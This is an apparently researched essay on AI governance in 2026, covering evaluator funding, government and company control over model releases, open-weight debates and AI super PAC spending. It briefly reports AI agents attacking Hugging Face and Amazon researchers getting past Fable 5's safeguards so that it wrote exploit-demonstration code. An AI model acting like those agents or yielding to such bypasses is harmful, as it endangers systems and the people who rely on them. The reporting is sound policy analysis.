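Coefficient recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. A reader who suspects the investigators of exaggerating can compare their account with those of Hugging Face, which disclosed the break-in in July, and OpenAI, which published its own technical report in August. Hugging Face was the victim and OpenAI had a strong incentive to play the attack down, so Coefficient's funding does not explain why both reported it. Redwood's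 and METR's interpretations of why the agents acted as they did warrant more caution, because they depend more on judgement.

Shared funding matters most when several groups agree. Imagine three evaluators who examine the same harmless model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly calling it dangerous. If their errors are independent, all three will make the mistake only once in a thousand cases. Now suppose that they share a donor and a set of assumptions, and that in 5% of cases these lead all three astray together. The chance that all three are wrong becomes:

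0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10³ ≈ 0.051

That is about fifty times higher, though no single evaluator has become much less reliable. Three reports from one circle may therefore deserve little more weight than one. The same holds when the evaluators all declare a model safe. If the donors own shares in the company that built the model, wrongly declaring it safe is the more likely mistake.

Donors also influence which questions go unstudied. A foundation that believes extinction is the greatest danger will pay for research on extinction, and the researchers it funds may do honest, accurate work. Policymakers who read only their papers would still get a distorted picture of which harms are most pressing. Ahmed's complaint that money has gone to speculative risks instead of everyday harms is about this kind of influence, so checking individual findings would not answer it.

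Public institutions offer some independence, but less than one might expect. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, but its Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million, also has money from Anthropic, OpenAI and philanthropic safety funders, according to Manifund. Agreement from outside the circle has to come from people whose careers and incomes don't depend on it.

The basic worry predates all of the donors. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that more capable machines would bring "the dominance of the machine" nearer. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, built their reputations before the safety field had much money, and both now warn of catastrophe. Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with them, thinks such fears are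 badly exaggerated. These examples show that concern and expertise are not confined to effective altruists, though the researchers' eminence doesn't settle who is right.

The broadest evidence is a late 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a safety research group, which asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences about the long-term effects of AI. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put it at 10% or more. Most thought good outcomes were likelier than bad ones. AI Impacts is part of the circle that critics describe, and most of the researchers it invited did not respond, so worried researchers may be overrepresented. Even so, too many researchers take the risk seriously for this view to be confined to a few people funded by Moskovitz.

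Agreement is wider on less dramatic harms. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed the research literature and found work on reliability, trustworthiness and benefit to society that goes well beyond extinction. It argues that AI safety should count as part of the ordinary safety of technology. Engineers with no ties to effective altruism also want to know whether a system will fail or do something its owner didn't ask for. Many would want a hacking agent tested before release and still think Coefficient overestimates the chance that AI will kill everyone.

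## The charge that a few people decide who may use AI

Suppose a test finds that a new model can break into other people's computers. Somebody then has to decide whether to release it, and to whom. A critic can accept the test result and still object that the same few companies and officials always make that decision. People made this complaint in 2019 about a model much less capable than today's.

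### From GPT-2 to Andreessen's meetings

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in a similar style. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), the company warned that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam, and it released only a much smaller version. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Others complained that they couldn't check claims about the model without running it.

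OpenAI withheld the full model for nine months, but a copy was available after about six. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, released a version they had trained with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. When OpenAI released the original, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That didn't show whether the delay had been necessary, since the model may have been harmless all along or the delay may have given people time to prepare. OpenAI alone had made every decision about the release.

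Andreessen later aimed the complaint at the government. On Bari Weiss's podcast *Honestly* in December 2024, he described meetings in Washington that spring with Biden administration officials. He said they told him not to fund AI startups, because the government meant to leave AI to two or three large companies that it would control and protect from competition. When he objected that universities everywhere taught the mathematics behind AI, the officials supposedly answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do so again. He cited the meetings as a reason for supporting Trump.

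Andreessen did not name the officials, and a remark from a private meeting is hard to check, but his story can be compared with the Biden administration's published decisions. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor the risks of open-weight models but not to restrict them yet, which is close to the opposite of reserving AI for three companies. In January 2025 the administration issued export rules that gave the largest American cloud companies an easier way to build data centres abroad. The rules also controlled exports of the most advanced closed models, but not models with published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rules before companies had to comply.

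Officials seemed comfortable dealing with a few big firms, but the published policy contains no plan to forbid startups. An official may still have said what Andreessen remembers, since officials sometimes say things that are not government policy.

### The letter of 24 July 2026

By the summer of 2026, much of the technology industry was worried about losing access to open models, mostly Chinese ones. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) mentions reports that some Trump administration officials wanted to limit such models, and a White House official's claim that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5.

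On 24 July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to share an open letter against restrictions. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories that day, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. They argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from depending on one provider. They also argue that a few closed models would be single points of failure, because outsiders can't see when such a model goes wrong.

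The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can recall a released model or easily trace modified copies. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power. The letter mostly objects to restrictions and, unlike The Dossier's essays, says almost nothing about the character of the people who favour them.

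Reports differ on whether OpenAI signed the letter because they describe different days. On the afternoon of 24 July, Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, correctly listed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as absent. A day later, TechRadar ran the headline *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) confirms that OpenAI and Google first abstained and then signed over the weekend. Both are among the more than 270 signatories listed by 3 August in the later edition of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), but Anthropic is not.

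OpenAI's position had never been far from the letter's. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing". Signing the letter also didn't oblige anyone to publish a model, so OpenAI could support other people's freedom to release weights and go on selling access to its own best systems.

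### Amodei's reply

Anthropic's absence led David Sacks and others to accuse it of using safety to protect its business. In a post Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He admitted that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would shield US companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

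He also argued that such a ban would not address the dangers he worries about. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for war or repression. A government could do this with a secret model, so it hardly matters whether the weights are public. To prevent this, he wants tighter controls on chips and the crackdown on distillation he had long supported. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open models may make this risk worse, but the attackers are unlikely to be law-abiding American companies. He wants mandatory testing before release to address this risk.

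Amodei agreed with the letter about access and competition. He disagreed with its claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and gave biology as his counterexample. A capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from materials that are easy to buy, whereas producing and distributing a defence would take years. The letter's claim could still hold for software, because a programmer can fix a flaw once and send the fix to everyone, though many users are slow to install it.

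Amodei would settle the question by testing models. Tests can show how much a model helps an attacker, but not how fast the defence would be, because that depends on hospitals, factories and officials. The letter's proposal has a weakness too, because its signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and by the time an open model's harm has been demonstrated, copies of it may be on thousands of computers. A rule for open models will accomplish very little unless it applies before release. That is why the two sides disagree more sharply about mandatory testing than about a ban, which Amodei also opposes.

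### A government that denies giving permission

The US government had already imposed restrictions while the companies were arguing about hypothetical ones. Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary testing scheme. A developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence or permit.

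Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

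Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic is defending its own product, but it adds that testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

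The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. It stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

Before that dispute was over, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. In a statement quoted in Combs's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (2026), OpenAI described the partners as those "whose participation has been shared with the government",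 which is not quite the same as saying that the government approved them.

GPT-5.6 became available to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after the request. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied this on 8 July, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

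The official was right about the law, but OpenAI's main rival had just lost its two newest models overnight. A company in OpenAI's position can reasonably treat a request as a demand. It may also want to keep the government as a customer. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a guide from the law firm Fenwick, mentions this pressure when it describes participation as voluntary.

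On 4 August officials showed the testing framework to the industry. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It exempts open models and does not restrict them after release. The White House decided not to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules", as quoted in Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

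The exemption looked less secure the next day, when Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told the companies they were considering whether to include open-weight models. By late November, officials had not included them. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* quotes a White House official who called strong support for open models the administration's "clear and long-standing policy". It also reports, citing unnamed sources, that Trump and Vance pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang after his resignation, partly because they saw him as the protector of American open models.

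The administration was considering a rule that would make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Two Republican House committee chairs wanted to stop federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open models, and to give American developers of open models more computing power.

Officials met privately with leading companies and discussed rules that outsiders could not read, which resembles what Andreessen said he heard in 2024. But Forlini reports that smaller companies attended too, and Axios' sources expect the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. The startups Andreessen funds can release what they like. Anthropic and OpenAI, which were supposed to benefit, faced the heaviest restrictions.

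### Who can stop a release

Several kinds of organisation can stop or slow a model, by different means and at different stages, though the word "gatekeeper" suggests a single point of control.

| Who | Can they block a release? | Can they delay one? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Yes, for their own models, until they publish the weights | Yes | OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for nine months |
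| Chip suppliers | No, once a developer has trained the model and has hardware to run it | Yes, by supplying too few chips or unsuitable ones | DeepSeek reportedly postponed a model in 2025 after trouble with Huawei chips |
| Cloud hosts | Only on their own services | Yes, if the developer has no other host ready | Microsoft cut off part of Israel's defence ministry from some AI services in 2025 |
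| European Commission | Yes, in the EU, under the AI Act | Yes | Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 |
| US agencies | Not by licensing, but export controls can have that effect | Yes, formally or by request | Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 had a limited launch |
| US states | Not under the California and New York laws | Slightly, through duties to publish documents | California's SB 1047 would have barred unreasonably risky releases, but the governor vetoed it |
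| Third-party evaluators | No, they only advise | Only if the developer agrees to wait | METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face after it had happened |

Chip suppliers have most of their power before a model exists. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had struggled to train its next model on Huawei's chips and had to delay the launch. Once training is over, a supplier can only make it harder for the customer to get enough hardware to serve millions of users. It can't switch off a model in the customer's data centre.

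A cloud host can refuse service to a customer who uses a model as well as to the company that built it. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after the Guardian reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Many people approved, but a private company had still decided who could use AI, and the safety field had no part in the decision.

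The European Commission has the clearest legal power. It can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would not retrieve the copies of an open model, though it would work on a closed one. National authorities can also act. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in the country for about four weeks.

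The American states have less direct control. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time of its release, so a company whose report isn't ready might have to delay the release. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure and fines, although a state could pass a stricter law if Congress allowed it.

Evaluators are at the bottom of the table. A damaging report can embarrass a company into changing its plans, and if a law required an evaluator's approval before release, evaluators would gain the power their critics fear.

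### Restricted releases

Developers' power to decide who may use AI is most visible in restricted releases. In April 2026 Anthropic shared Claude Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, only with selected partners, according to The Information's report on GPT-5.6. The same month, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised a cybersecurity model to a select group of approved users and said the company would work with the government on "trusted access for cyber", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026).

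In June Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. The public got Fable 5, which had safeguards against hacking, while members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending software, got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. After the export controls, even Glasswing members needed government approval. The government approved access for a set of US organisations on 26 June, and Anthropic continued to coordinate with it on access for the others.

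OpenAI followed the same pattern with GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities. Other customers could use the model for almost everything else, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

Such a list is understandable because a tool that finds flaws in software helps whoever gets it first, and the companies that maintain the most widely used software can fix the most flaws. But those companies are among the largest in the world. Anthropic names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as Glasswing partners, and all three also host its models. A small security firm outside the programme can't scan its clients' code with the best tool and has to compete with firms that can.

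To widen access, Trump's order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It does not specify how a hospital should apply, and Axios could not establish in August which organisations would count as trusted partners or whether foreign governments could be among them.

The restrictions also affect people who are on no list. Anthropic deliberately sets Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and sends those requests to an older model. When few requests are malicious, even a very accurate filter will mostly catch innocent users. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 out of a million requests are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would stop 99 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones, or about a hundred harmless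 requests for each malicious one. Briefly blocking a hundred programmers may be justified if it stops one serious attack, but the programmers did not choose that tradeoff, and Anthropic says many of them have complained.

### How long a restriction lasts

The Dossier's June essay objected to limiting access "indefinitely". A limit on access to a closed model lasts, in effect, only until others publish an equivalent. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones overall. In July the UK AI Security Institute estimated that they were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

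Applied to a hacking ability that a company restricted in April 2026, these lags give:

- April + 4 months = August 2026
- April + 7 months = November 2026

By this estimate, an open model with roughly the same ability would have arrived between August and November, and anyone with suitable hardware could then use it without Anthropic's permission.

Several things could make the wait longer. Open developers learn partly by distilling closed models, which is difficult without access to them. If the lag is counted from Fable 5's public release in June, the range moves to October 2026 to January 2027, and Fable's safeguards would still hide most of the ability that open developers wanted to copy. The lag estimates are also based on test scores, and a model that matches another's score may do worse on a real network with defenders watching. Tighter chip controls would slow open developers down,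 and the best of them might stop publishing weights.

The wait could also be shorter if someone steals the closed model's weights, or if a skilled attacker gets similar results from a weaker model with better tools. An average lag is only a rough guide to when a particular ability will appear.

A delay of a few months can give programmers useful time to repair software before attackers get an equally capable model. Suppose a restricted model finds 600 serious flaws in common software, and programmers repair 100 a month. If an open model with the same skill appears after four months, 200 flaws remain for attackers to find, but if it appears after seven months, none remain. Real repairs go less smoothly because users have to install them, and a new model would find flaws the old one missed.

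The official review adds little to this. Fenwick points out that the 30 days come before the partners receive the model, so the public waits longer than that. If the partners then had it to themselves for two weeks, as they did with GPT-5.6, the public would wait about six weeks in all. The White House originally considered a 90-day review.

Each restriction is therefore temporary, as long as other developers remain free to publish. But companies restrict each new ability they build. By the time an open model matches Mythos, Anthropic and OpenAI will probably have something better that they also reserve for selected customers. The small security firm eventually gets every tool, but months after the firms on the list. Mandatory testing of open models could lengthen that delay, especially if a failed test prevented publication.

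### Four meanings of "democratising" AI

Critics of restricted access often say they want to democratise AI. *Democratising AI* (Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, 2023) finds that people use the phrase for at least four different aims. Foundation for Freedom Online accused one of the paper's co-authors, Aviv Ovadya, of moving from censorship to AI safety.

- **Use:** more people can use AI systems.
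- **Development:** more people can help to design and build them.
- **Profits:** more people share in the money that AI makes.
- **Governance:** more people have a say in decisions about AI.

Progress towards one aim need not bring progress towards the others. Suppose a hospital in Ohio downloads Kimi K3 and runs it on its own computers. Its doctors can use a strong model without sending patients' records to another company. Its programmers can take part in development by adapting the model to medical language. The profits go mainly to whoever sold the hospital its computers. Governance stays the same, because Moonshot decided what to train, what to leave out and when to publish, and neither the doctors nor the voters of Ohio had any influence over those decisions.

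The July letter is strongest on use and development. Its signatories also promise that the benefits will spread across the economy, but lower prices and more competition are not the same as a share of the profits. They say very little about governance beyond what policymakers should avoid restricting. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* quotes a later statement in which Huang wrote that all Americans should share "the freedom to build with AI", which is also a promise about development.

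The aims can also conflict. Voters might decide, through a legislature, that nobody should publish a model that helps people make viruses. That would be democratic governance, but it would reduce access. Seger and colleagues argue that governance has the principal role, because somebody has to settle trade-offs between wider access and its risks. Their argument leaves open whether a developer may rightly publish a model before anyone has voted.

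Restricted release is no more democratic, since Anthropic's list of partners and the unpublished White House framework both limit use without giving the public a vote. A critic who wants democratic governance has reason to object to the framework's secrecy even if its tests are excellent.

### The firms behind open models

The hospital may still depend on the large technology companies. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Nature, 2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West accept that openness can make a system more transparent and let others reuse and extend it. But they argue that openness alone does little to spread power, because the things needed to build AI on a large scale remain in few hands.

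Computing power is the clearest case. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and Nvidia dominates the market for them, helped by CUDA, the software programmers use to run AI on its hardware. Most developers who can't afford a data centre rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Data is another obstacle. Preparing a good dataset takes a lot of labour, much of it badly paid, and companies that publish their models' weights often don't release the training data.

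Even free software can strengthen the company that makes it. Developers build models with tools such as PyTorch, which began at Meta, and TensorFlow, from Google. Widder and colleagues argue that when outsiders adopt such a tool, their work fits easily into that company's products, and students learn the company's methods before they look for a job. They also observe that companies use the word "open" in lobbying to present an exemption for themselves as a gain for everyone.

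Since 2024, Chinese developers have produced open models that compete with the best American ones, so fewer people now depend on Meta to give away a good model. But further down the supply chain, concentration has if anything increased. Nvidia now owns Hugging Face, the site where much of the world downloads open models, and still sells the chips that run them. Nvidia led the July campaign against leaving AI "in the hands of a few providers", but Widder and colleagues would count it as one of those providers.

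The argument has a limit, though, because depending on a supplier is different from needing its permission. Once the hospital has a copy of Kimi K3 and the computers to run it, neither Nvidia nor Moonshot can take the model away, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 in an evening. Tom's Hardware notes that anyone can also download versions of leading Chinese models whose safeguards other people have removed. Even if Nvidia deleted those versions from Hugging Face, people who had already downloaded them would still have them.

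## Who pays for the campaigns and how they reach the public

Many more voters have seen an election advertisement, a short video or a post on X about AI than have read The Dossier's essays or the letter in which technology companies defended open models. These advertisements, videos and posts were often paid for. The money that went to super PACs is easy to trace, but the rest went through nonprofits, consultants and marketing firms that can keep their donors and clients private.

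### The two election networks

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation of AI, started in August 2025. It follows the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the method is to build an enormous fund, use it to punish candidates who favour rules the industry opposes, and give money to allies in both parties. A few months later, two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, started Public First, a rival network that supports stricter rules.

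By 14 October 2026, Leading the Future's main committee had received $75.98 million, according to the federal filings summarised in Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. It had passed $47 million to other committees and spent nothing directly on candidates. Its affiliate American Mission spends on Republicans and another affiliate, Think Big, spends on Democrats, so adding the transfers to the affiliates' spending counts the same money twice. A total of more than $140 million also circulates, and probably includes pledges or gifts made directly to the affiliates.

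Nearly all of the main committee's money came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. Anyone who objects to a small, wealthy group steering AI policy has reason to object to these donors too, although they are publicly identified.

Leading the Future can only partly be described as OpenAI's super PAC. Brockman donates personally, and OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. But Brockman has described his political donations as serving OpenAI's mission. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, advised him on them and discussed the super PAC with Andreessen Horowitz before it launched. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites a New York Times report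 that Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million in September.

Federal records to late October show how the two networks spent their money on congressional races.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| All primaries | $27.38 million | $23.33 million |
| Of which, on Alex Bores | $8.16 million against him | $13.16 million for him |
| General election | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |

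Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state legislature, then ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost in June. The networks spent 42% of their primary money on the race. Accounts of the contest as an industry attack on a safety advocate are accurate, but they omit that the side that wanted stricter rules spent $5 million more on it than the industry side.

Most viewers would not have learned from the advertisements what the donors wanted. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One from Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA". Another promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican whom Leading the Future supported, as a "MAGA warrior". In New York, Think Big attacked Bores, a former Palantir employee, over Palantir's work for the immigration agency ICE,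 even though Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is a donor to the network. Public First also picked themes for their appeal, praising Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee for her work on children's online safety.

Both networks were trying to elect people who would later vote their way. These advertisements neither attack nor defend safety experts, and they could win over a viewer without using the word "gatekeeper".

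Leading the Future became cautious after the primaries. Sledge calculates that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs went to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest bet in November, on a Senate seat in South Carolina, failed, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, reports that the network still had $34 million in cash.

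Totals for "the AI industry" can mislead because they may include money from both sides of the dispute over regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts contributions from AI companies and leading figures to super PACs and dark-money groups at more than $180 million before the midterms. That total includes money from Andreessen and Brockman, but also $40 million that Anthropic gave to the opposing camp, so at least that much of it was not money against regulation.

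### Hidden payees and hidden donors

Leading the Future names its donors but makes it hard to see whom it pays. It has sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny. American Mission used one called Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big used Lantern Production Consultants. The public can see payments to these corporations but not which suppliers the corporations then paid. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on money in politics, filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission in May alleging that this breaks the disclosure rules. The allegation remains unproven, and Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

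Public First is centred on a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action, which funds three super PACs, one for each party and one that supports both. In the spring of 2026, Transformer reported that the nonprofit's only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million on condition that it not be used to influence federal elections. Transformer also found that the nonprofit had sent at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. If the nonprofit kept its agreement with Anthropic, all of that $5.5 million came from donors it has not named and declined to discuss.

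The super PACs have also received direct donations, and those donors are public. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, and Peter Lofgren, another Anthropic researcher, also contributed. Cohen told Transformer that hiding some donors behind a nonprofit "seems pretty standard", and the practice is common in Washington. But Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its main AI policy issue, and by this measure it discloses less about its election money than Leading the Future does.

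Anthropic gave the nonprofit a second $20 million in July, under a similar restriction. The restriction matters less than it appears to, because the gift can free up other money for elections. Suppose a group needs $20 million for policy work and $20 million for elections, and has raised $20 million from other people. If Anthropic pays for all the policy work, the group can spend the other $20 million on elections and run more campaign advertisements, even though none of Anthropic's money pays for them.

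Anthropic also has a commercial interest in some of the policies the network supports. Public First Action backs export controls on advanced chips, which would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and transparency rules like those Anthropic already follows. The group presents its work as a fight against "Big Tech", although when it began doing so its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which was then worth $380 billion.

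The same questions apply to two smaller groups on the same side. DREAM NYC, a New York super PAC, supported Bores, and Transformer reports that a government accountability group thinks the PAC's ties to his campaign raise concerns about illegal coordination. Guardrails Alliance, the campaign group that Shaunna Thomas heads, spent over $1 million against each of two candidates Leading the Future had backed, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported these sums but did not name any donors.

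### Money announced and money spent

In March 2026 a third organisation, Innovation Council Action, announced that it would spend more than $100 million on the midterms. Its public leader is Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff. According to Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*, the group plans to support candidates who favour deregulation, oppose those who want stricter rules, and score lawmakers on how closely they follow Trump's AI agenda. The White House had been annoyed that Leading the Future also helped Democrats, and the new group promised to avoid that.

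Three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no trace of the money. One of the group's officers had filed to dissolve it on 29 April and withdrawn the filing 11 minutes later. The next day he closed a PAC that shared the group's website. Federal records showed no donations to other PACs, neither Meta nor Google had any record of advertisements, and a video praising American AI companies had 15 views. A spokesperson said earlier reports about the group's spending and structure were still accurate, and that the plans had never depended on the PAC that closed.

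By November the $100 million had still not appeared, but the group had sponsored a policy event with Breitbart News, and its director of government affairs had registered as a lobbyist. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found a filing in Utah that listed three directors. Mark Woolway is president of Craft Ventures, the investment firm that David Sacks founded, and Brian Murray is its chief operating officer. The third, Chris Applegate, appears to be a fundraiser who manages Vice President Vance's donor relations.

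Craft Ventures said it is neither a donor nor involved, and that its employees may join nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The filing doesn't contradict this, because directors don't have to be donors. It does show that two of Sacks's senior colleagues help govern a group that repeats his warnings about "regulatory capture", though it remains unknown who pays for those warnings.

Transformer's search for the missing $100 million is good evidence that the group stayed out of the elections, but much weaker evidence that it spent nothing. A nonprofit that buys campaign advertisements for a federal election must tell the Federal Election Commission. If it pays influencers to share an article about AI policy, it generally doesn't have to, and its total spending stays private until it files an annual tax return.

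Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found early pages, which the group later took down, that called worries about jobs, energy use and AI safety "hoaxes". Calling these worries hoaxes both denies them and accuses the people who raise them of deception.

Meta set up its own committees in 2025, including the American Technology Excellence Project and another for California. Fox News reported that Meta would spend roughly $65 million on the effort, mainly on state races. This was a planned amount, like Innovation Council Action's $100 million. States keep their own election records, so Sledge's federal figures don't include money Meta spent on races for state legislatures, which have passed most of the AI laws that bind companies.

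### Consultants and a list of supporters

Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4) that works on public opinion and legislation. Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reports that Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, oversaw a $10 million advertising campaign for a federal law to override state AI rules. Most of that money must have come from other donors or from later gifts.

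The people behind the campaign have done similar work for other industries. Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run Leading the Future. Moffatt co-founded the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory, where Leamer was once a vice president. Vlasto, a former aide to Democrats, is also a spokesman for Fairshake. Leamer previously spoke for the Digital First Project, part of a nonprofit that people at Targeted Victory had set up. That nonprofit spent $200,405 of its $266,405 with Targeted Victory in 2022 (75%) and $344,038 of its $399,473 in 2023 (86%).

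Transformer finds this troubling because Leamer appeared to be an independent voice on technology. Meta reportedly hired Targeted Victory in 2022 to turn the public against TikTok, and the Digital First Project ran anti-TikTok advertisements in early 2023. The timing shows that an official-sounding project and a consultancy can be hard to tell apart, but it doesn't prove that Meta paid for the advertisements.

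Leamer responded by accusing Transformer's editor and staff of having worked for, or taken money from, organisations "committed to an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI", including Open Philanthropy. Transformer's funding is relevant to judging its reporting, and it publishes a list of its donors. Leamer did not dispute the tax filings, and he would not provide a list of the donors to his own organisations. Transformer also revealed Public First's anonymous funding, which made people much closer to Transformer's own funders uncomfortable.

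In early 2026 Build American AI began to advertise a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* looked up what it had paid Google and Meta for the advertisements that collected the names. By the beginning of March they had cost between $500,000 and $600,000, which gives:

- $500,000 ÷ 500,000 names = $1.00 a name
- $600,000 ÷ 500,000 names = $1.20 a name

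The true figure could be higher if some people signed up twice or if the group also paid for names elsewhere, and lower if some supporters found it without an advertisement. Leading the Future later claimed that the list had close to a million names, but the advertising figures stop in March, so they can't be used to calculate the price of the newer names. The advertisements had 10 to 12 million views. If they produced the whole list, between 4% and 5% of views led to a signature.

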